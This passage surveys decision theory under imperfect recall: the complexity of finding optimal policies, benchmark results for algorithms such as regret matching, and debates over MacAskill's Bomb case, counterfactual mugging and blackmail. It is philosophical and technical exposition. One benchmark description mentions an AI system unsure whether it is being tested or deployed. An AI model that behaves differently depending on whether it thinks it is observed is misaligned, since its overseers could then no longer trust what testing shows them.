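CDT can therefore endorse the best policy, but it may also endorse worse ones, as it did with C and X. The result fails for some problems in which the dependence is discontinuous, such as those with a predictor who fills the box whenever the agent is more likely to one-box than two-box. In some of these problems, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT compatible with the best policy every time. The proofs also assume that the agent and everything that depends on her randomise independently.

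A defender of CDT may also question why she should believe she might be part of the predictor's forecast if the predictor has studied her brain scan and never simulated anybody. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything certain to act as she does. But someone who finds that natural has probably already accepted that the forecast changes with her output.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

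If an agent forgets nothing, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This is no longer guaranteed if the agent forgets. The score becomes a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, and Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can arise this way, so maximising the score is as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given score is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. This holds even when the problem has a single information state and the agent acts at most three times. It also holds for problems without absentmindedness.

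Equilibria are easier to find. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, collect the known results for a single agent:

| Task | Very small error allowed | Moderately small error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy can reach a given score | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

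"Very small" means that the number of correct digits may grow with the size of the problem. The upper limits for EDT assume a fixed number of acts per state. PLS and CLS are classes of problems that can be solved by repeated improvement, in steps for PLS and continuously for CLS, though this may take an enormous number of improvements. Researchers believe that both classes are easier than NP-hard problems, but that no fast method solves every problem in either class.

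An equilibrium that is quick to find may score poorly. Deciding whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given score is also NP-hard, as is the same problem for EDT equilibria.

It can even be hard to work out how much a better memory would be worth. With perfect recall, the driver would get home every time and score 4, three times his best score without it. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study problems without absentmindedness and consider the largest such ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce for a given pattern of forgetting. They prove that deciding whether this largest ratio reaches a given threshold is complete for a class one level above NP, so the decision is probably harder than finding the best policy.

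### What the algorithms find in practice

Until recently, researchers worked through small examples by hand. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first set of benchmarks and reports results for several algorithms on 61 problems. Some involve an AI system that can't tell whether it is in a test or the real world, others involve systems that must delete private information, and the rest are randomly generated.

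Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished only on tiny problems. The other algorithms look only for CDT equilibria. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest. *Regret matching*, a method behind programs that beat professionals at poker, reached equilibria faster than gradient ascent, often by orders of magnitude.

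Regret matching keeps a running total for each act of how much better that act would have been than the current mixture, and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. In the driver's case, with each exit weighted by the chance of reaching it, driving on is worth 4 − 2*p* and leaving is worth 4*p*.

1. Start at *p* = 1/2. Driving on is worth 3, leaving 2 and the mixture 2.5, so the totals are +0.5 and −0.5. Only driving on has a positive total, and *p* becomes 1.
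2. At *p* = 1, driving on is worth 2 and leaving 4, while the mixture is worth 2. The totals become 0.5 and 1.5, so *p* becomes 0.5/2 = 0.25.
3. The next three values of *p* are about 0.73, 0.66 and 0.667.

Regret matching also found policies that scored at least as high as those from gradient ascent, and often higher. Tewolde and colleagues call this surprising, because regret matching's success in two-player games with opposed interests gave little reason to expect it. But on problems too large for Gurobi, beating gradient ascent doesn't show how close a policy is to the best one.

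### Measuring a deviation before the start or on the spot

An algorithm that stops after finitely many steps usually returns only an approximate equilibrium, so one needs a measure of how much the agent could still gain by deviating. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues measured this gain from the agent's current situation, given that she is in the relevant state. Their 2026 paper measures it ex ante instead. For a policy *x* and a mixture of acts α in state *I*, it uses

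U(*x*) + Σ_a (α(*a*) − *x*(*a*)) × (slope of U in the direction of *a*),

where U is the score and *x*(*a*) is the probability that the policy gives to *a* in that state. The policy is an approximate equilibrium if this never exceeds U(*x*) by more than a chosen tolerance.

The 2023 paper explains that the other measure, the value on the spot, is difficult to use because calculating it from the slope requires dividing by the expected number of visits. If the agent hardly ever visits the state, a small error in the slope can become a large error in the value. The paper could therefore place the search for CDT equilibria in CLS only for problems with a known lower limit on how often the agent visits any state she can reach. The ex-ante measure needs no division and uses the slopes that the algorithms already calculate.

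The drawback of the ex-ante measure is that it is lenient about rare situations. Suppose the agent reaches some state once in a million runs, and her policy picks an act there that is worse by 1,000 units. Ex ante she loses 0.001, so the policy passes at a tolerance of 0.001. Once she is in that state, she loses the full 1,000. If the aim is a high score, the ex-ante measure is the right one, since the score gives that state the same tiny weight. But someone who wants a policy that is defensible in every situation it leads to would reject that measure. The two measures are equivalent for reachable states only when the tolerance is zero.

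The ex-ante figure for an act can also be higher than the score of any available policy. For a driver who always drives on, the formula gives leaving a value of 3, but his best policy scores only 4/3. The formula starts from his current score of 1, subtracts the loss of 1 from leaving only at the first exit, and adds the gain of 3 from leaving only at the second, though he can't deliberately do either. The figure still correctly shows that he should leave more often.

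## Whether the best-scoring procedure says what it is rational to do

In counterfactual mugging, an unlucky agent who follows the best-scoring policy loses $100. In a case MacAskill describes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, she dies. He argues from this case that a theory that recommends such a policy can't be right about which acts are rational. His opponents answer that the policy was good and the agent had terrible luck.

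### Bomb

The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but if Left contains a bomb, she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right. It is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see a bomb in Left, and the predictor left a note confirming that it predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to her choice.

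According to MacAskill, she should take Left under FDT and pay the $100 under CDT and EDT. To score her policies, we also have to know what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. The real agent could be in either of two information states, "Left is empty" and "Left has a bomb", so there are four policies. In the table, death counts as a loss of a trillion dollars, and the scores are rounded.

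| On seeing Left empty | On seeing a bomb | Score if the simulated agent saw a bomb | Score if the simulated agent saw an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | −$10⁻¹² | −$10⁻¹² |
| Take Left | Take Right | −$100 | −$10⁻²² |
| Take Right | Take Right | −$100 | −$100 |
| Take Right | Take Left | −$100 | −$10¹² |

Suppose the simulated agent saw a bomb. Someone who would take Left even on seeing a bomb nearly always finds Left empty and pays nothing, but once in 10²⁴ cases she finds a bomb and dies. Someone who would take Right on seeing a bomb nearly always finds one and pays $100. If death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, always taking Left scores −*D*/10²⁴. That beats −$100 unless *D* is above 10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. People accept far larger risks of death than one in 10²⁴ when they drive across town to save $100.

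Now suppose the simulated agent saw an empty box. Wei Dai, in a comment on MacAskill's post, points out that the simulated agent would obviously take it, so a real agent who sees a bomb must be facing the predictor's one mistake. The real agent's output on seeing a bomb then affects only what she does there, so the agreement result applies and the best policy is to take Right. UDT agrees with common sense in this case, so MacAskill has no objection.

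So the case is a problem for the score only if the predictor tested how the agent would respond to a bomb. Most of the arguments below assume that it did.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring, she should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this principle. The agent choosing between Left and Right does not need to calculate an expectation, because she knows that taking Left means burning to death and taking Right means losing $100.

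You might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that you are certain of whatever belongs to your evidence, and that a similar principle would work for near certainty.

Several commenters on his post note that the principle also requires Parfit's hitchhiker to refuse to pay the driver once she is safely in the city, and someone looking at a full transparent box to take the extra thousand as well. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore already rejects the principle.

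In one commenter's example, which needs no unusual predictor, a person never lies but may refuse to answer questions. If she answers whenever she is innocent, her refusal will reveal that she is guilty. To make her silence uninformative, she has to stay silent when she is innocent too. Suppose she is guilty with probability 0.2, exposure lowers her utility by 100, and uninformative silence lowers it by 10. Speaking only when innocent scores 0.2 × (−100) = −20, and always staying silent scores −10. But when she knows she is innocent, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to speak, which avoids the loss of 10.

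Another commenter suspects that much of Bomb's persuasiveness comes from how people react to tiny chances of something horrible. Most people would not press a button that paid $100 but carried a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs with probability *e*, a procedure that takes Left when it sees the fine scores −1,000*e*, and one that takes Right scores −100(1 − *e*), so Left scores higher when *e* is below 1/11. With a 5% error rate, Left scores −$50 and Right scores −$95.

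Taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs in this version too, because the agent can see that it will cost her $900 more than Right. But it is much easier to imagine a sensible person paying the fine than taking the bomb. The change makes MacAskill's example somewhat less horrifying without changing the principle.

### Judging a bet after losing it

Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. We normally judge a bet by the odds the gambler faced when he took it.

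He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way of reliably getting agents into it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. He thinks we should judge agents by how they handle the whole construction. To get one committed Left-taker in front of a bomb, you would have to run MacAskill's construction about 10²⁴ times. Over those runs, one Left-taker would die, and Left-takers would together save about $10²⁶ compared with Right-takers.

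Unlike the agent, who can still take Right, the gambler in Demski's comparison has normally lost his stake once the dice have landed and has nothing left to decide. The agent could agree that taking Left was an excellent policy and still ask why she should go through with it. The comparison assumes that her choice is part of a bet she has already made.

Vaniver's reply to MacAskill uses a bet that the loser can back out of. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, with $2 to win and $1 to lose. If you win, the predictor will pay only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. If you lose, you can pay or back out, and your choice affects nothing else in your life. You call heads, and the coin lands tails.

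Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, you should back out and keep your dollar. But if you would back out, an accurate predictor won't pay you when you win, so your policy scores $0. Paying scores 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, paying scores *a* − 0.5 and backing out scores 1 − *a*, so paying is better when *a* is above 0.75. Vaniver complains that the principle stops you from cooperating with yourself across the different ways the coin might have landed.

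This is a better comparison than the gambler because you still have a choice to make. But you agreed to the bet before the toss, and many people would pay for that reason, whereas the agent in Bomb never agreed to anything. Vaniver's example also assumes that the $2 you would have won on heads gives you a reason to pay even after tails. A defender of CDT can say that it was worth being the kind of person who pays, but that handing over the dollar is a waste.

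That is close to MacAskill's own objection. He doesn't find it compelling to assess an agent by how well she does in possible worlds that she isn't in. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by such a test, depending on which worlds we may pick. This last point has a good answer. The setup lists the possible worlds and their probabilities, so once we have chosen a starting point, we can't pick the ones that suit us.

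His main point is harder to answer. Everybody gives weight to possibilities that might still happen, but they disagree about whether to keep giving them weight once they have been ruled out. Vaniver admits that doing so needs a justification and that the case for it hasn't been as compelling as it should be.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

A forum post from August 2025, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, argues that the agent knows less than MacAskill thinks. The simulated agent sees the same things as the real one, so neither can tell which she is. If she is the simulated one, taking Left leads the predictor to leave that box empty and doesn't kill anybody.

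The post illustrates this with two identical rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide which room you will wake up in, then offers you a box. The box contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. The expected value of taking it is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Asking whether you should take the box given that the coin landed tails would be pointless, because you can't know that it did. The post argues that counterfactual mugging has the same structure if Omega makes its prediction by simulating how you respond when asked for the money on tails.

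If this is right, the agent can justify taking Left without giving any weight to worlds that she knows aren't real. If she always takes Left, each run of the problem contains one simulated agent who sees a bomb and, on average, 10⁻²⁴ real agents who see one. The simulated agent saves the real agent $100 by taking Left, while a real agent who sees a bomb loses *D* by taking Left. The average gain and loss are equal at *D* = 10²⁶, the same figure as before.

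But a commenter on the post asks what happens if the predictor worked out the agent's choice by analysing her brain, without ever running a simulation. FDT would still recommend Left, and every policy would have the same score as before, but the agent would no longer have a reason to think she might be simulated. The argument therefore depends on a detail of how the predictor works that doesn't affect the scores.

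Another participant in the discussion agrees that FDT doesn't require the agent to wonder whether she is in a simulation, and thinks the trouble comes from the note. She might find no note, a note saying "Left" or a note saying "Right", which makes three information states and eight policies. If the predictor hardly ever leaves a note, it nearly always forecasts what she would do without one. The best policy is then to take Left when there is no note and Right when a reliable note says "Right". As with Dai's empty box, she survives because the predictor wasn't forecasting her response to what she now sees.

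### Agents who care only about their present selves

Dai also thinks that one version of MacAskill's argument works against UDT. Suppose the simulated agent did see a bomb, and the agent in front of the boxes accepts that she might be simulated. Suppose she is also selfish in the sense that she cares about what happens to the person now looking at the bomb, and not about any copy. She can reason that if she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death, so she should take Right.

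UDT can't represent these preferences. Its utility function assigns values to complete histories of the world, but the selfish agent also cares which person in the history is her. If two cases share the same history and differ only in which person she is, UDT must value them equally. In effect, Dai says, this forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies. He thinks people plausibly do have some selfish values of this kind, so a decision theory for people may have to handle them. He sees less of a problem for AI systems, since it doesn't seem to make sense to build such values into them.

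A commenter replied that even this selfish agent, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. On this view, she takes Right only because she failed to make a commitment that would have benefited her. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment and that, given her values, Right was now the rational choice. He didn't know how to argue against this without showing that something was wrong with her values.

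The commenter then suggested that the agent could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a new utility function that counted only the copies who had failed to commit themselves and had seen a bomb. Following UDT would then mean taking Right. Dai accepted this but said that the agent would no longer be selfish in the original sense. Her new values would be perhaps rather alien, and she might reasonably want to think for a long time before adopting them.

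This is a serious concession from the person whose post led to UDT. The score adds up all the payoffs in the setup, whether or not they go to the person who is now deciding. This is easy to miss in most of the earlier examples, because it is natural to assume that you care as much about the money you would have received on heads as about the money you will lose on tails. Someone who doesn't care about the money on heads can calculate the score correctly and still find no reason to act on it.

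### A standard for acts and a procedure to follow

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which acts are right, from a *decision procedure*, which is what someone should follow when choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better to follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and still think that people should follow simple rules such as "almost never lie".

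He reads CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts, and FDT as mostly an account of the best procedure to have. If so, he says, they aren't really rivals. He suggests that followers of CDT can have everything they want by applying their theory to anything one might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, which he calls Global CDT, it can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates, because other people can often tell what sort of person you are.

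He also doubts that any of the standard theories would be the best-scoring procedure, because nobody could carry out their calculations all day and people do better with quick heuristics. Demski answers that we can evaluate the output an algorithm gives for one particular input, rather than a whole way of thinking, and that the limits of human brainpower matter much less there. If changing that output also changes what a predictor running the same algorithm does, Global CDT itself implies that "Left" is the best output for the algorithm to give on seeing a bomb.

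Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his examples is a man who can make a single $1 payment to a blackmailer to prevent a scandal that would ruin him. The blackmailer predicts his behaviour extremely reliably, and wouldn't have blackmailed him if he were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz calls it "insane" to refuse for that reason, because the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

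As in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, refusing scores higher only if the blackmailer rarely targets refusers by mistake. But Schwarz would presumably give the same verdict however rare the mistakes were.

Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted to build an agent with the highest lifetime utility should consider how the agent's dispositions would affect the situations it got into. But he doesn't think this settles which act is right in any of those situations. The engineer could also leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent cares about. For example, a man proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay blackmail even if he follows CDT.

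Schwarz makes the same point about a prisoner and her clone. If both confess, they each get five years in prison, and if both stay silent, they each get one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose the prisoner cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if the prisoner also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. So silence is never worse given what she cares about, and it may be much better. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given us such feelings for this reason. His agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he says that problems like that practically never arise in a world like ours.

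Greene would say that both sides are asking the same question, namely which act is rational. For those who run experiments on acts, it is the most effective act, and for those who run experiments on decision theories, it is the act that the most effective theory recommends. The second view is what MacAskill calls an *indirect* criterion. Some moral philosophers similarly judge rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. An indirect criterion does evaluate acts, so one can't dismiss it as being only about procedures. But its defenders have to explain why an act should count as rational when another available act would do better. Greene's main explanation is that it would be odd if being rational were a handicap.

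His approach also makes the verdict on Bomb depend on when the long-dead predictor died, because it doesn't count predictions made before the agent was born. If the predictor died before her birth, no theory she adopted could have influenced the prediction, and taking Left would only get her killed.

Schwarz's Procreation case shows why one might want a restriction like this. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father faced the same choice and probably followed the same theory, so if that theory advised against having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist. Suppose your life is worth 100 without children and 20 with them, and not existing is worth 0. Suppose also that your father's choice matches yours with probability *r*, and that otherwise he has children anyway. Having children then scores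 20 and not having them scores 100(1 − *r*), so having them is the best-scoring policy when *r* is above 0.8.

Yet everyone who faces this choice already exists, and those who decline have much better lives than those who don't. This seems at least as awkward for the score as Bomb, because it doesn't depend on an extremely unlikely error. You can avoid the result by starting the setup after your birth, but you would need a reason to start there that doesn't also exclude Omega's coin toss.

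### Installing a different procedure

MacAskill argues that saying FDT gets more utility begs the question, because the dispute is about how to calculate expected utility. Supporters of CDT think two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem. On this view, every theory comes out best when expected utility is calculated the way that theory recommends.

Demski replies that the theories differ in whether their followers would choose to keep them. Suppose a follower of CDT can decide today which procedure she will use next week, and a 99% accurate predictor will examine her tomorrow. Installing a procedure that one-boxes will cause her to average $990,000, while keeping CDT will cause her to average $11,000, so CDT recommends replacing itself. A follower of EDT who expects to face the transparent boxes has a similar reason to switch, since she would average $11,000 with EDT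 and $990,010 with the best policy. Demski says a follower of FDT would choose to keep it.

This argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. CDT recommends adopting a new procedure only where the change will have good effects, so it would have an agent one-box against predictors who examine her after the change and two-box against those who examined her before it. It would never recommend installing a disposition to take Left in Bomb, because the predictor died long ago. EDT might, if she hadn't yet looked in the box, since installing the disposition would be evidence that Left was empty.

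Defenders of CDT can also deny that a criterion of rightness has to recommend its own use. MacAskill notes that some people would do worse by utilitarian standards if they learned that utilitarianism is true, perhaps because others would see them as manipulative. That would be a reason for those people not to think about utilitarianism, but it wouldn't show that utilitarianism is false.

Demski replies that distinguishing carefully between acts, policies and procedures clarifies his argument without blocking it. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts. He says only that CDT and EDT clearly fail to be stable in this way, and leaves open whether FDT succeeds and whether other theories do too.

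Stability alone can't make a procedure rational. A procedure that always picked the first option on a list would be stable if "make no change" came first. But stability is an advantage in a theory that someone means to live by. Unlike someone who follows the best-scoring policy, a person who accepts CDT has to expect that she will sometimes want to stop being guided by it.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

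One-boxers have long put this question to two-boxers. Greene discusses the answers given in 1981 by David Lewis and by Gibbard and Harper. He thinks they meant only that one-boxing, which the predictor rewards, happens to be irrational, and not that the predictor rewards irrationality, as people sometimes read them.

On this reading, defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) don't need to complain about the predictor. If acts should be judged by their effects, it isn't puzzling that people who choose well sometimes do badly, just as good drivers sometimes get stuck in traffic.

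Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give the defender of CDT the sharper reply that the question compares the wrong groups of people. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers who walk into a room with the same contents. One-boxers tend to walk into better rooms, but that is irrelevant under CDT, because nobody already in a room can choose which room they walked into.

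Schwarz builds this reply into a test. He doesn't think comparing average winnings among selfish agents is an adequate way to find the right theory. He would rather compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. For example, you could give each agent one turn with a full transparent box and one turn with an empty one. An agent who always takes both boxes averages $501,000, while an agent who takes only the full box when it is full, and both boxes otherwise, averages $500,500. Under the setup's probabilities, the first agent scores $11,000 and the second scores $990,010.

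The score is designed to include any effect a procedure has on which situations its users get into, while Schwarz's test is designed to exclude it. He says he can't prove that his test is better, just as he doesn't think anyone can prove from neutral premises whether one should pay the blackmailer.

The question about riches doesn't always favor EDT, though EDT's supporters traditionally ask it. In Isaacs and Levinstein's main example, John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell where a light flashes. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever the light is red, he can pay $1 to ensure it is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

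Under EDT, John should pay. If he is someone who pays, some of the red lights he sees are rigged, so seeing one is weaker evidence that the coin landed tails. In a version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full, paying lowers the probability he assigns to being tortured from 0.9 to about 0.87. But paying doesn't affect the coin, so he faces torture half the time either way. Paying also costs him $1.09 on average (0.5 × $2 + 0.09 × $1), because he pays twice if the first light is red and once if only the second is.

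According to CDT, FDT and the score, he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that any sensible theory is optimal by its own standard, so the strongest argument against a theory is a case that makes its standard look foolish. Their example makes EDT's standard look foolish. One-boxers think the two-boxers' empty boxes do the same to CDT's, and MacAskill thinks Bomb does the same to the idea of judging acts by a policy's score.

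### Keeping commitments

One attempt to end the dispute, proposed in 2026, treats FDT and UDT as theories of commitment and leaves the question of which act is rational to the established theories. On this reading, an agent resolves once, as early as she can, to act from then on in whatever way it would have been best to commit to in advance. If she later pays Omega or refuses a blackmailer, she is keeping that resolution, and she needn't claim that the act is the best one available to her now.

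The idea is attractive partly because almost everyone agrees that it can be rational to bind yourself, and that the hitchhiker would be wise to do so before the driver looks at her. A commenter on MacAskill's post argues that in Bomb, anyone who could commit herself in advance to burning to death if she saw a bomb would certainly do it, because the commitment all but guarantees that she will never see one. The proposal also makes it easier to understand the person who takes Left. She resembles someone who keeps a terrible promise more than someone who has misjudged which box is better for her.

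A resolution works less well when the prediction came first, and McClennen's resolutions had the same problem. To cover the forecast of a predictor who is now dead, you would have to resolve, as in Meacham's rule, to do whatever you would have committed yourself to beforehand. According to CDT, extending the resolution that far has no benefit, because a new resolution can't affect an old forecast.

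The proposal also leaves open what the agent should do when she is looking at the bomb and wants to break her resolution. Dai doubts that people can currently make such commitments truly binding. If she can still take Right, a defender of CDT will say that she should, and that her earlier resolution gives her no reason to die for $100 that she can no longer save. A defender of the best-scoring policy will say that someone who would take Right at that point never made the commitment, and that an accurate predictor would have known it.
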